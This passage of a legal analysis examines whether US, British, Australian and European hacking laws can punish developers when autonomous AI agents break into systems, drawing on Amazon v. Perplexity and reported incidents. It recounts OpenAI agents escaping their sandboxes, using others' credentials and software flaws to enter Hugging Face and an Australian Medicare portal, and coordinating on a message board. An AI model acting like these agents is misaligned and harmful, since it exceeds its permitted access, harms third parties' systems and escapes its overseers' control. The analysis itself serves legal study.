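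Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, also doubts that a criminal case would succeed, but for a different reason. He told the news agency AFP, in an article published by The Straits Times, that a defendant would have to be at least reckless, which he described as being "substantially certain" that the crime would occur and going ahead anyway. That is closer to the Model Penal Code's definition of knowledge than to its definition of recklessness, so recklessness is easier to prove than Calo suggests. His conclusion still holds for these offences because they require intentional access.

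Other areas of criminal law punish people for recklessly allowing something dangerous to cause harm, but the CFAA has no equivalent offence of recklessly causing a break-in. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?* describes the case of Marjorie Knoller, a Californian whose two large dogs killed a neighbour. She had ignored repeated warnings and about 30 earlier incidents, and a jury convicted her of offences including involuntary manslaughter. Indiana prosecutors charged Ford with reckless homicide over a fire in a Pinto car, but the jury acquitted the company. In Arizona, prosecutors charged the backup driver of a self-driving car that killed a pedestrian but found no basis for charging the company. None of the prosecutors had to prove that the defendant intended the attack, the fire or the crash. These cases suggest that a history of warnings can matter a great deal and that convicting a manufacturer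 is hard.

### Ways to supply the intention

*An innocent instrument.* A person can commit a crime by using someone who doesn't know what they are doing, such as a courier who unknowingly delivers a bomb. Under 18 U.S.C. § 2(b), a person is guilty if they "willfully" cause an act that would be an offence had they done it themselves. The AI agent need not be capable of guilt for the person using it to be guilty, so an operator who orders an agent to hack an airline could not use the agent's role as a defence. But the prosecutor would have to prove that somebody at OpenAI wilfully caused the entry into Hugging Face, with the intention that the hacking offence requires. Starting a test that leads to an unwanted intrusion is not enough. Voss compares this route to the rule that an owner who orders a dog to attack is responsible because the owner had the intent.

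Aiding and abetting is even less promising. It requires someone else to commit the crime, but here software would carry out the break-in. The helper must also want the crime to succeed.

Under the doctrine of *wilful blindness*, courts may treat a person as knowing a fact if they deliberately avoided learning it. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case that drew on criminal law, the Supreme Court required that the defendant believe the fact very probably exists and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. Recklessness is not enough. A prosecutor would need evidence such as a message from a manager who suspected that agents were inside other companies' systems and told staff not to check the logs.

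The public evidence is weaker than that. OpenAI's responders investigated the alerts in June and July and repaired the flaws they found, which is some evidence against deliberate ignorance. But KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI has admitted it did not monitor its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. OpenAI may have been careless or reckless if it skipped that monitoring to save time or money, but a prosecutor would have a case for wilful blindness if it did so to avoid finding out about break-ins. Even then, wilful blindness would establish only knowledge, and the three remaining offences require intentional access.

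A large company may have all the relevant facts without any one employee knowing them all. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court allowed a jury to add together what different employees knew and treat the total as the bank's knowledge. Other courts have been wary of using this method to prove intent. At OpenAI, one team knew about the agents' message board, on-call staff knew that agents were probing the network, and the leaders who handled the July response lacked some of this information. A court that combined these facts could find that OpenAI knew its agents were getting out of their sandboxes, but not that it knew of the entry into Hugging Face while it was happening, because there is no sign that any employee knew even part of that. A court also cannot combine several employees' knowledge to show that the company had a purpose that none of them had.

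*Earlier incidents.* Johnson quotes Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at the firm Rimon, who believes that only the first company to suffer such an incident can plead ignorance. After a second, third or fourth, he argues, a developer can no longer deny knowing what its agents can do. This argument has become stronger since July. Anthropic, Meta and Google have all reported intrusions by their own models, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI agents are hacking companies. Who’s legally responsible?*. In November, California alleged in a civil suit that OpenAI had admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* notes that this does not mean 80 successful attacks, and that no court has tested the allegations.

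Kajunju's argument is good support for finding recklessness in a later case, but whether it proves knowledge depends on what a developer has to know. A company that runs tens of thousands of agents may be practically certain that one of them will break into something, without knowing which agent, when, or whose computer. Criminal law rarely treats this statistical certainty as knowledge of a particular crime. A car maker is practically certain that some of its customers will die in crashes, but it has not knowingly killed them. The case for knowledge is stronger when the developer can predict the intrusion more specifically. If, after an intrusion, a developer reran the same test with the same model and open connection, a jury could well find that the developer knew what would happen.

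A prosecutor would then still have to prove that this knowledge amounted to intent. Of the five offences in the table, only (a)(4) is satisfied by knowing access, and it also requires an intent to defraud. Congress changed "knowingly" to "intentionally" in (a)(2) in 1986, and the Senate committee explained in its report that the access had to be the person's conscious objective. Older criminal law often treated a practically certain result as an intended one, so a court might find intent if a developer repeated a test knowing exactly where its agents would go. Such a ruling would extend the usual reading of the Act, and none of the facts published about July show a developer repeating a test with that knowledge.

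The Justice Department's failed case against FedEx also shows the risk of relying on knowledge alone. The government alleged that the company kept shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies after repeated official warnings. According to Just Security, prosecutors dropped the charges four days into the trial. The judge had reportedly doubted that they could prove FedEx knew of the illegal drugs and intended their illegal distribution.

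### Will anyone bring a charge?

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026, about six weeks before the Hugging Face intrusion. Section 4 directs the Attorney General to prioritise hacking, identity fraud and wire fraud cases against anyone who "utilizes AI" to access or damage a computer illegally. It specifically includes people who use AI agents to take data unlawfully for a later criminal or unlawful purpose.

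The order creates no new offence, and only Congress could do so. Its wording is aimed at people who use AI to commit crimes, which doesn't describe a company that loses control of a test. The order may have made an investigation more likely, but a prosecutor still has to prove the same elements as before. Cohen and colleagues therefore overstate its effect when they say that companies testing agents with reduced safeguards may now face legal exposure that did not exist a few months earlier. Mondaq's *AI Authentication Management* describes the identity fraud statute, section 1028, as well suited to autonomous attacks because it broadly covers the misuse of credentials. But the statute's offences require the defendant to act knowingly, so the same problem would arise with the passwords and tokens that OpenAI's agents used.

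Officials have shown little interest in charging a developer for an accident. At a congressional hearing in September 2026, Senator Josh Hawley questioned the FBI director, Kash Patel, about the July attacks. According to the Los Angeles Times, Patel called them "the new frontier" and said the bureau needed to pursue people who created rogue models "with the intention to commit a criminal act". He also said that the authorities could not punish someone who lawfully created a model that a criminal then altered. No outside criminal was involved in the July attacks, so his answer did not fully address OpenAI's conduct. Attorney General Todd Blanche said more generally that the Justice Department would investigate anyone associated with AI who broke criminal law.

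Former federal prosecutors disagree about whether the department could bring charges. Leonard Bailey, who led the cybersecurity unit in its computer crime section, told Johnson, "I would not be looking at a CFAA charge as the statute exists today." The Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times quotes Kiran Raj, another former official, as saying it would be a "pretty big stretch" to claim that the companies intended the intrusions. Michael Zweiback, a former cybercrime prosecutor in Los Angeles, thinks the department has statutes it could use against a company that tested its agents recklessly. In his view, if an escaped agent caused substantial damage, prosecutors would have to decide whether to make an example of the company. The charging policy lists deterrence in a new area of criminal activity as a factor in favour of a case, but only where the evidence is likely to support a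 conviction.

Cohen and colleagues advise companies to document each decision to reduce safeguards, including the risks considered and who approved it, because a company can use a careful analysis to answer a charge of recklessness. The same document would also prove that the company was aware of the risk, so it helps the defence only if the precautions were reasonable and the company actually took them.

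No federal charge over the OpenAI or Anthropic intrusions had been publicly reported by December 2026. The FBI had not announced an investigation when the Los Angeles Times article appeared in late September. Hugging Face's chief executive said on 31 July that his company would not take legal action for the time being, but federal prosecutors can bring a case without a victim's consent.

The states have been more active. In August, 15 Republican attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records (Mack 2026, *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*). Delaware's Department of Justice has served the company with an investigative subpoena (Baker 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*). California sued OpenAI on 16 November for public nuisance and unfair competition, alleging inadequate security and monitoring (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI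 over Hugging Face hack*). These are civil claims, and California does not have to prove intentional access, which a prosecutor would have to prove under the CFAA.

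## Whose access is it when an agent acts for a user?

When a person sends an agent to a website through a browser on their own computer, the US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), probably treats the person, rather than the agent's developer, as accessing the site. The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, whose territory includes California, reached that conclusion on 4 August 2026 in *Amazon v. Perplexity*. It was the first federal appeals court to rule on AI agents and the CFAA, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). The ruling helps developers whose shopping and booking agents work this way. It helps less when the developer runs the agent on its own servers, and hardly at all when the agent has no user, as when OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face.

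### How Comet shops on Amazon

The AI search company Perplexity makes a web browser called Comet. It includes an optional agent, which the court called the Assistant, and the law firm Ropes & Gray explains how it works. Suppose a user logs in to Amazon and asks for coffee filters. The browser loads Amazon's page as usual. The Assistant then sends a screenshot of the page to Perplexity's servers, which return an instruction on where to go next. The browser requests that page from Amazon, and the cycle repeats. Throughout, only the user's browser exchanges data with Amazon.

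Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that it would not allow the company's AI products in its store, but Perplexity went ahead. Perplexity also declined to give the Assistant its own "user-agent string", a label that software sends with each request, which would have let Amazon recognise and block the agent. In a cease-and-desist letter of 31 October 2025, Amazon (2025) accused Perplexity of deliberately evading identification. It said that Perplexity's terms gave the company broad rights to collect customers' passwords and payment methods while disclaiming responsibility for keeping them safe. Some of its complaints were commercial, such as that Comet did not let customers add a product to an existing delivery. Amazon sued in November under the CFAA and its broader Californian counterpart, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act (CDAFA).

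### The injunction of March 2026

On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney, of the federal district court in San Francisco, granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. It barred Comet's agent from the password-protected parts of Amazon's store. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, she found that Amazon was likely to win because it had not authorised Perplexity's access, regardless of what its customers had allowed.

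Her order relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 Ninth Circuit decision. Power Ventures ran a website where people could manage several social networks in one place. It sent messages through Facebook with its users' permission and continued after Facebook told it to stop. The court held the company liable under the CFAA because its users' permission was no longer enough once Facebook had expressly withdrawn its own. Judge Chesney likewise treated Amazon's letter as ending any right of access that Perplexity could claim through its users. Perplexity objected that this would let any platform shut out outside agents regardless of what users wanted, according to PYMNTS's *Perplexity Asks Federal Court to Lift Amazon Shopping Agent Ban*.

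The injunction had little practical effect because by 17 March the Ninth Circuit had put it on hold pending appeal. The judge had refused Perplexity's request to make Amazon post a $1 billion bond in case the injunction proved wrong, according to PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back*.

### The appeal court's reasoning

*Power Ventures* was mainly about permission. On appeal, Perplexity argued that permission was irrelevant because it had never accessed Amazon's computers. It compared the Assistant to a browser feature that fills in a user's address. Amazon replied that the Assistant was not passive, since Perplexity's servers sent it instructions for navigating the store, according to Mondaq's *Web Scraping Digest*. At the June hearing, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be handing Perplexity a key, which Perplexity then uses to enter Amazon's computers, according to a Reuters report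 carried by Stockopedia.

Judge Milan D. Smith Jr., writing for the three judges, came down on Perplexity's side. His reasoning had four steps:

1. To "access" a computer means to enter it.
2. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and "whoever" means a person, which includes a company.
3. The Assistant, however advanced, is a tool and not a person, so it cannot be the one that accesses Amazon.
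4. The user's browser contacted Amazon and Perplexity's servers did not. The user therefore made the access, with the Assistant's help.

Even if the Assistant is a tool, it could be Perplexity's tool rather than the user's, because Perplexity built it and was directing it while it acted for the customer. The judges decided the case on the route that the data took. In a passage quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026), they accepted that the Assistant needed instructions from Perplexity's servers as well as from the user. But they considered instructing a browser to enter a website different from entering it.

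The court also distinguished *Power Ventures* by the route the data took. In that 2016 case, the company's own systems had caused messages to appear on Facebook, and the judges simply assumed that this was access. The court found a closer parallel in *Meta v. BrandTotal*, a 2022 district court case about a browser extension that collected data Facebook had already sent to the user's computer. The Assistant does more than that extension did, because it chooses where to go, but in both cases the company's servers had no direct contact with the website.

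The court also applied the rule of lenity, under which judges read an ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favour. Amazon's case was civil, but the same words in the CFAA also define the crime, so they must have the same meaning in both kinds of case. The judges feared that Amazon's interpretation could make people criminals merely for using an AI browser.

Their own interpretation does not entirely remove that risk, because it treats the user as the person who accesses Amazon. In comments added to McCarthy's (2026) post, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, asks whether Amazon could now bring hacking claims against its customers. Such a claim would probably fail, because a customer who logs in with her own password has permission to access the site, and under *Van Buren* a forbidden purpose does not turn permitted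 access into hacking. A ban on a *method* of browsing is slightly different, but it looks more like a contract term than a barrier to access.

The court held that the user was the relevant person under both laws, but this is less convincing for California's statute, the CDAFA. It also covers a person who causes access, and Perplexity's instructions cause the browser's next request in any ordinary sense of the word.

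Finally, the judges weighed the harm to each side. They thought Amazon's argument that the Assistant might miss the best price or product was weak and abstract, and Amazon's security concerns did not persuade them. Judge Smith wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

### What the court left open

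The court said it was not creating a new legal regime for AI agents. It did not decide whether Perplexity might be liable for the Assistant's actions in other contexts, including tort claims, which are civil claims for wrongful harm. It also left open whether, on different facts, Perplexity might control the Assistant in such a way that the company itself accessed Amazon's servers. Because the appeal concerned a temporary order, the court ruled only on whether Amazon was likely to win.

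In a footnote, the judges added that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. Breaking such terms can have serious consequences for a company that has accepted them, as in the hiQ case, which Ropes & Gray cites. The Ninth Circuit held in 2022 that hiQ's collection of public data from LinkedIn profiles was not access without authorisation. The district court then found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

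In August, Amazon asked for a rehearing before a larger panel of judges, arguing that the ruling had weakened website owners' ability to set terms for "potentially destructive AI agents" (MediaPost, *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*). A software trade association supported the request in a brief, citing "profound uncertainty" about when an agent's operator is responsible for what the agent does (MLex, *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI*, 2026). The court denied the request on 10 September, and no judge asked for a vote (Search Engine Journal, *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say*).

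*Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon then filed an amended complaint on 21 September, accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with how Perplexity's servers behaved. If Amazon can prove that Perplexity's servers did contact Amazon's, the main ground for the August ruling disappears.

At a hearing on 20 November, the district judge indicated that a claim about tinkering by Perplexity's employees might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). That would fit the appeal court's reasoning, since an employee who enters Amazon's systems is a person and not a tool. By 1 December the judge had dismissed parts of the amended lawsuit but allowed the claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity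 Clear Dismissal Bid*). The design of the mobile version could matter a great deal, because if it sends requests to Amazon from Perplexity's servers, the company can no longer say that only the user's device sends them.

### Changing one fact at a time

*The agent runs on the developer's servers.* Muse, a personal agent that Meta launched in September 2026, works from a "dedicated computer in the cloud" that Meta provides for each user, so its requests to Amazon do not come from the shopper's device. Cooley warns that agents built like this carry greater legal risk, and Amazon could argue that Meta is accessing its store much as Power Ventures accessed Facebook. Meta has declined Amazon's request to remove the store from Muse.

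Meta could reasonably argue that when someone rents a remote computer and shops on Amazon from it, the customer is the one visiting Amazon, rather than the hosting company. Goldman points to *Cablevision*, a copyright case about a remote video recording service, in which the users made the copies because they pressed the button, although the company owned the equipment. But Meta does more than rent out a machine. Meta says its software inserts the user's real password as a request leaves the machine, so that the AI model never sees it. That may be good security, but it also means that Meta's system submits the password to Amazon, so a court could decide either way.

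*The agent continues after the user leaves.* Suppose the shopper tells the agent to buy the filters when they fall below ten dollars, then goes on holiday. Her absence should make little difference to whose access it is. The student in *Morris* was responsible for a program that spread on its own, and a shopper who sets a standing order has at least chosen the store. If she cancels the order and the agent carries on, she is no longer directing it, and the access more naturally belongs to the party that keeps it running.

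*The agent exceeds its instructions.* The booking agent that guesses a password to an airline's staff portal is the hardest case for the Ninth Circuit's approach. If the agent is built like Comet, the request comes from the traveller's laptop. Applied literally, the ruling would make the traveller the person who accessed the portal, although she never intended to. The developer would not have accessed anything, even though its servers sent the browser the password to try. Nobody would then be liable under the CFAA for what was an ordinary break-in to the airline's system.

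A court would have good reasons to avoid that result. The Ninth Circuit described a user who employed the Assistant "to carry out specific acts", and this traveller did not ask it to guess passwords. The Ninth Circuit's reservation about developers that control their agents could also allow a court to treat the developer as the one who made the access. The law firm Shumaker observes that courts may have to decide whose conduct and whose intent to attribute to an agent's actions. The airline would still have to prove that the developer intended the access.

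If the developer sets the agent's task and runs the agent on its own machines, there is no customer to whom a court could attribute the access. The agent is still a tool, and only the developer could be using it.

OpenAI was in that position in July, and several facts of the Hugging Face incident fall outside the ruling. OpenAI chose the task and started the agents, which did not reach Hugging Face through a customer's browser. A Comet user logs in to her own account, whereas OpenAI's agents got in with other people's credentials and through software flaws. A shopper's permission could not cover that kind of access.

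OpenAI could therefore not use *Amazon v. Perplexity* to argue that the access was someone else's. If anything, the ruling makes it easier to attribute the access to OpenAI, because it rules out holding the agents themselves responsible. Even with the ruling, the required intention is still missing, and Hugging Face would also have to prove it in a civil claim under the CFAA.

### Who should decide whether an agent may enter?

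Amazon argues that a business should be able to refuse an agent even when its customer wants to use one. It compares agents to food delivery apps, which it says should operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. On 20 September it began blocking Muse with a notice that "an unauthorized AI agent" violated the Conditions of Use its customers had accepted. Meta is not a party to those conditions, so Amazon was enforcing its contract with the shopper because it objected to Meta.

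Amazon also has money at stake. It earned about $68.6 billion from advertising in 2025, according to PYMNTS, and an agent sent to buy coffee filters may ignore sponsored products. Amazon has its own shopping agents too. One of them, Buy for Me, shops on other companies' sites, but Amazon says the agent identifies itself and lets brands opt out.

On the other side, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, supported Perplexity in a joint brief with Mozilla, the research group EleutherAI and two other organisations (EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026)). The court quoted the brief's point that Perplexity's servers never directly access Amazon's. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Knight First Amendment Institute, which works on free speech, also asked the court to reject Amazon's broad interpretation of the hacking laws (Knight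 First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*). Part of their concern is that if a company can withdraw permission by letter and then rely on a criminal statute, its business preferences can determine what counts as a crime.

A proposal from Harvard would go further and presume that a user's agent is authorised. If this worked as presumptions normally do, a website that wanted to exclude the agent would have to prove a reason beyond its own objection.

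Goldman sees no easy answer. If websites can create legal barriers by writing them into their terms, people may become liable for everyday browsing without knowing it. But Amazon had made its wishes very clear, and server owners need some way to keep hostile visitors out.

Requiring agents to identify themselves would not settle the dispute alone. Amazon already uses robots.txt, a file of instructions for automated visitors, to tell 99 named agents to stay out of its entire site. An agent that identifies itself is easy to block, so users would have a choice only if the law also limited the reasons for which a website could refuse agents.

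### Senator Warner's bill

The AI AGENT Act (S. 5051), Senator Warner's pending bill on consumers' agents, would allow an agent access only if the user has control over it. The user's delegation to the agent would have to be limited in scope, recorded and revocable. The bill also provides for registration with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC).

In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, the court asked which computer had contacted Amazon's servers. Under the bill, what the shopper had allowed would matter more, and it would make no difference whether her agent ran on her laptop or in Meta's cloud. She might authorise the agent to buy coffee filters from Amazon for up to 20 dollars, and cancel that permission a week later. If the agent ordered a coffee machine, the limit on scope would be evidence that it had exceeded her instructions. If it kept shopping after she cancelled, there would be a record of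 when her permission had ended.

This is a better test than the route the data takes, because developers can change the route without giving the user any more control. A company could move its agent onto customers' laptops to benefit from the August ruling and still give customers no way to limit or stop the agent. Registration could also help a website tell a customer's agent from an intruder. But a registered agent may still misbehave, and the recorded limits help the website only if the agent obeys them or other software enforces them.

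The bill is also of little use where no consumer has delegated anything, as in the Hugging Face incident.

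## Do hacking laws outside the United States reach autonomous agents?

British, Australian and European hacking laws would probably not punish a company for an intrusion that nobody at the company intended or knew about. Their access offences, like those in the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), depend on a person's state of mind. Australia comes closest to an exception, because a prosecutor there can sometimes use a company's culture to prove its intention. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme.

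### The United Kingdom

Under section 1 of the *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, a person commits an offence by causing "a computer to perform any function" with intent to secure access to a program or data. The access must be unauthorised, and the person must know this at the time. The maximum sentence is two years.

"Any function" is very broad. Starting a program is enough, the computer can be the defendant's own, and the attempt to gain access need not succeed. An engineer who launches an agent has therefore caused a computer to perform a function, however many steps the agent then takes by itself.

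The knowledge requirement is much harder to meet. An engineer who starts a test against practice targets intends only access that the company has permitted. If she learns the next morning that the agent broke into a stranger's server overnight, that does not make her earlier command a crime. But each later command is a new act, so if she sends the agent back into the server to finish the test, she has probably committed the offence.

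Section 1 also provides that the intent need not be directed at any particular program, data or computer. English juries may find that a person intended a result if it was virtually certain and the person knew that, under the House of Lords' decision in a murder case, *R v Woollin* (1998). If the same rule applies to section 1, a company that knowingly repeated a test in which a break-in was virtually certain could be guilty without knowing whose computer its agents would enter. That would make the British offence somewhat easier to prove than the American one. It would still not obviously cover the Hugging Face intrusion, because nobody at OpenAI is known to have been virtually certain that a break-in would happen.

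Section 3 covers unauthorised acts that may impair a computer, a program or data, and carries up to ten years in prison. The person must know that the act is unauthorised, and must either intend the impairment or be reckless about it. The offence includes causing an act to be done, so a person can commit it through software.

A prosecutor would have to decide which act to charge. OpenAI launched the test on its own computers, which it was entitled to do. The agents' commands inside Hugging Face were unauthorised, but by OpenAI's account no employee knew about them at the time. Proving recklessness wouldn't solve this problem because, as under the CFAA, recklessness applies only to the damage.

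Section 3ZA, *Unauthorised acts causing, or creating risk of, serious damage* (2015), was added for attacks on targets such as critical infrastructure. It covers acts that cause, or create a significant risk of, serious damage to human welfare, the environment, the economy or national security. The maximum sentence is 14 years, or life in the most serious cases. Here too the defendant may be reckless about the damage but must know that the act is unauthorised. If an agent escaped during testing and shut down a hospital's systems, its developer could therefore have foreseen that danger and still not be guilty under this section.

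To convict a company, a British court would also need to find that someone senior enough to represent it committed the offence. The traditional test looks for the company's "directing mind and will", usually a director or someone with similar power. The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 made companies liable for economic crimes committed by senior managers acting within their authority, and the Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in 2025, proposed the same rule for all offences. The wider rule would make it easier to convict a large company for what a manager did, but only if a manager had the required knowledge.

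The long debate about reforming the Computer Misuse Act has mostly concerned legal protection for security researchers. The Home Office began a review in 2021, and in December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at a legal defence for researchers who find and report security flaws. This defence would protect people who knowingly enter a system for a good reason, but it would not make a company liable if its agent entered one without the company's knowledge. The official legislation website lists no outstanding changes to section 1 or section 3 of the Act.

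### Australia's computer offences

Section 478.1 of the Commonwealth Criminal Code makes it an offence to intentionally cause access to restricted data, or modification of it, knowing that the access or modification is unauthorised. The maximum sentence is two years. Section 477.2 contains a more serious offence, with a maximum of ten years, for a person who modifies data knowing that the modification is unauthorised and is reckless about whether it will impair the data or the computer.

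The Code addresses causation and intent, two questions that are harder to answer in other countries. A person "causes" access if their conduct substantially contributes to it, which could easily describe launching an agent. A person intends a result if they mean to bring it about or are aware that it will happen in the ordinary course of events. A developer that knows its agent will break into a system therefore can't deny intent by saying it wanted something else. Awareness of a mere risk is only recklessness, which is not enough for the access offence.

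The agent in the Medicare case was researching spending on medicines. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), it was an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of the company's public models. After trying and failing to get non-public data from another government body, it found a way to make the Medicare server run instructions sent through the public reporting page. It read parts of internal program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

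A prosecutor would first have to show that the files were restricted data, which the Code defines as data that an access control system protects. The agent needed no account or password, so OpenAI could argue that nothing restricted access to the files. But the page existed to provide statistics to the public, and the agent had to exploit a flaw to get anything else. That is probably enough to show that the files were restricted, although a court might want evidence of the specific control the agent bypassed.

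OpenAI's other Australian incidents may be easier to classify. TechRadar's *OpenAI’s AI accessed government files, and its disclosure email was weirdly cheerful* reports that agents found an exposed access key for a health reporting system in Victoria and retrieved configuration details and survey statistics. If the agents used the key to get in, they passed an access control much as an intruder with a stolen password would.

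Proving the mental element would be harder in both cases. OpenAI said it did not intend the activity, and its security team had documented the Medicare breach by 12 August, almost two months after it happened. Unless an employee noticed the breach earlier, nobody at OpenAI knew about it while it was happening.

### Can a company's culture supply the intention?

Part 2.5 of the Criminal Code could make a company liable even when no employee is guilty. Section 12.2 attributes the physical part of an offence to a company if an employee, agent or officer carried it out within the scope of their job or authority. "Agent" here means someone who acts for the company in law, so it probably doesn't include software. But the engineer who launched the AI agent is an employee, and launching it may have substantially contributed to the access.

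Section 12.3 then attributes intention, knowledge or recklessness to a company that "expressly, tacitly or impliedly authorised or permitted" the offence. A prosecutor can prove this in several ways:

- the board intentionally or knowingly carried out the conduct, or authorised or permitted the offence;
- a "high managerial agent", meaning someone senior enough to represent the company's policy, did so, unless the company proves that it took due care to prevent it;
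- a corporate culture directed, encouraged, tolerated or led to the breach;
- the company failed to create and maintain a culture that required compliance.

Corporate culture means an attitude, policy, rule, course of conduct or practice, across the company or in the part where the activity took place. So a prosecutor could focus on one research team. In the Medicare case, she might point to a practice of giving agents internet access with few safeguards, and to the agents at OpenAI that had been getting past their restrictions since May. She would not need to find one person who had both launched the agent and intended the break-in.

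OpenAI would have good answers. The agent was supposed to find public statistics, and the company discovered the breach by searching its own records. It could also argue that supervising software poorly is different from having a culture that tolerates hacking. Section 12.3 partly supports that argument. Where an offence requires intention or knowledge, a prosecutor can't prove that element by showing only that the board or a senior manager was reckless. A court may therefore hesitate to infer intention from a careless culture, although this restriction doesn't mention culture.

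The Code's rule on corporate negligence, in section 12.4, fits the facts better, but it can't be used to prove these computer offences because they require more than negligence. The rule allows a court to consider a company's conduct as a whole. It treats inadequate management, control or supervision of staff as evidence of negligence, along with failure to get important information to the people who need it. OpenAI's own account of the Hugging Face incident suggests that this second kind of failure occurred.

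A conviction based on corporate culture is therefore possible but unlikely. Prosecutors have seldom used these provisions in any field. If all of OpenAI's conduct took place abroad, the Attorney-General would also have to consent to the prosecution.

### What Australia did about the Medicare breach

In September the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said the incident "definitely does raise questions about whether the law has been broken", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. A taskforce was to examine the question, and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the investigation would consider a referral to police. Some experts wanted a prosecution (Information Age, *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack*, 2026).

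By November there had been no police investigation. The Australian Federal Police told a parliamentary inquiry into AI that this was because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The same article says that the agent accessed the data "without breaking any current law", but the police's answer doesn't establish that, since they had not investigated. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Albanese did not answer directly when asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law.

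On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review into the breach, but did not publish the review itself. One recommendation is to consider criminal penalties for "egregious regulatory non-compliance" and a new "failure to prevent" offence. A company responsible for developing an AI model that engaged in harmful conduct would commit the new offence if the company had failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

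The Australian proposal would change the law much more than its name suggests. Australia already has an offence of failing to prevent foreign bribery, and Britain has similar offences for bribery, tax evasion and fraud. All of them require a person associated with the company to commit a crime first. The proposal replaces that crime with harmful conduct by a model, so a prosecutor would not need to prove that any human committed a crime. The trial would mainly concern what the company did to control the model.

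The proposal names the company responsible for developing the model, so it might not cover an operator that carelessly runs another company's model. It also requires harm, so it might not cover the Medicare breach that led to it if reading internal files doesn't count as harm. Albanese called the breach "minor" in terms of personal privacy. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) reports that he gave no direct answer when asked whether the incident would have breached the planned laws.

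OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised for the breach at the parliamentary inquiry, which has since published its final report. Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) lists independent evaluation of models and deadlines for reporting incidents among the report's 46 recommendations. The committee also wants to stop regulators from using companies' mandatory reports of possible unauthorised activity to penalise them, though regulators could still investigate independently. This might be useful because the government learned of the Medicare breach only when OpenAI reported it. None of these recommendations changes the current law, and the government plans to introduce its AI legislation in 2027.

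### Europe's rules on lack of supervision

The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, a 2001 Council of Europe treaty, requires its members to criminalise intentional access to a computer "without right". The United Kingdom, Australia, the United States and most of Europe have joined it. Article 12, on corporate liability, covers offences that a person in a leading position commits for the company's benefit (paragraph 1) and offences made possible by such a person's lack of supervision or control (paragraph 2).

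Under the second paragraph, a company can be liable for a lack of supervision only if it made it possible for a natural person acting under the company's authority to commit one of the treaty's offences for the company's benefit. This is not a general duty to control AI agents. Suppose a sales manager at a travel company knowingly uses an agent to break into a competitor's booking system, and a director ignores obvious signs of it. The company can be liable even if the director did not know about the break-in. If the agent breaks in without any employee intending it, the paragraph does not apply, because the lack of supervision has not enabled a person to commit an offence.

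Article 10 of Directive 2013/40/EU, the European Union's law on attacks against information systems, contains almost the same rule. It refers to "a person under its authority" without specifying a natural person, so it could cover an offence by, say, a subcontracting company. The phrase is unlikely to include software, which is not a person of any kind in EU law. According to its recitals, the directive also does not impose criminal liability on people who act without criminal intent, for instance because they did not know that access was unauthorised.

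A victim could argue that this reading defeats the purpose of the rule. Companies are supposed to supervise those who act for them, and it seems odd for liability to disappear when a company replaces an employee with software. The argument has some force as a reason to change the law, but a criminal court can't normally extend an offence by analogy. Nor does the treaty or the directive directly create a crime for companies. Both require governments to legislate, and the European Court of Justice has held that a directive cannot by itself create or increase criminal liability. Both also allow civil or administrative penalties for companies, so a government could adopt a broader rule for AI agents without using criminal law.

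The benefit requirement would also cause a dispute. OpenAI gained nothing from the Hugging Face data, but the agents were working on a test that the company ran for its own purposes. The operator's benefit would be easier to show if a booking agent broke into an airline's portal to find cheap fares.

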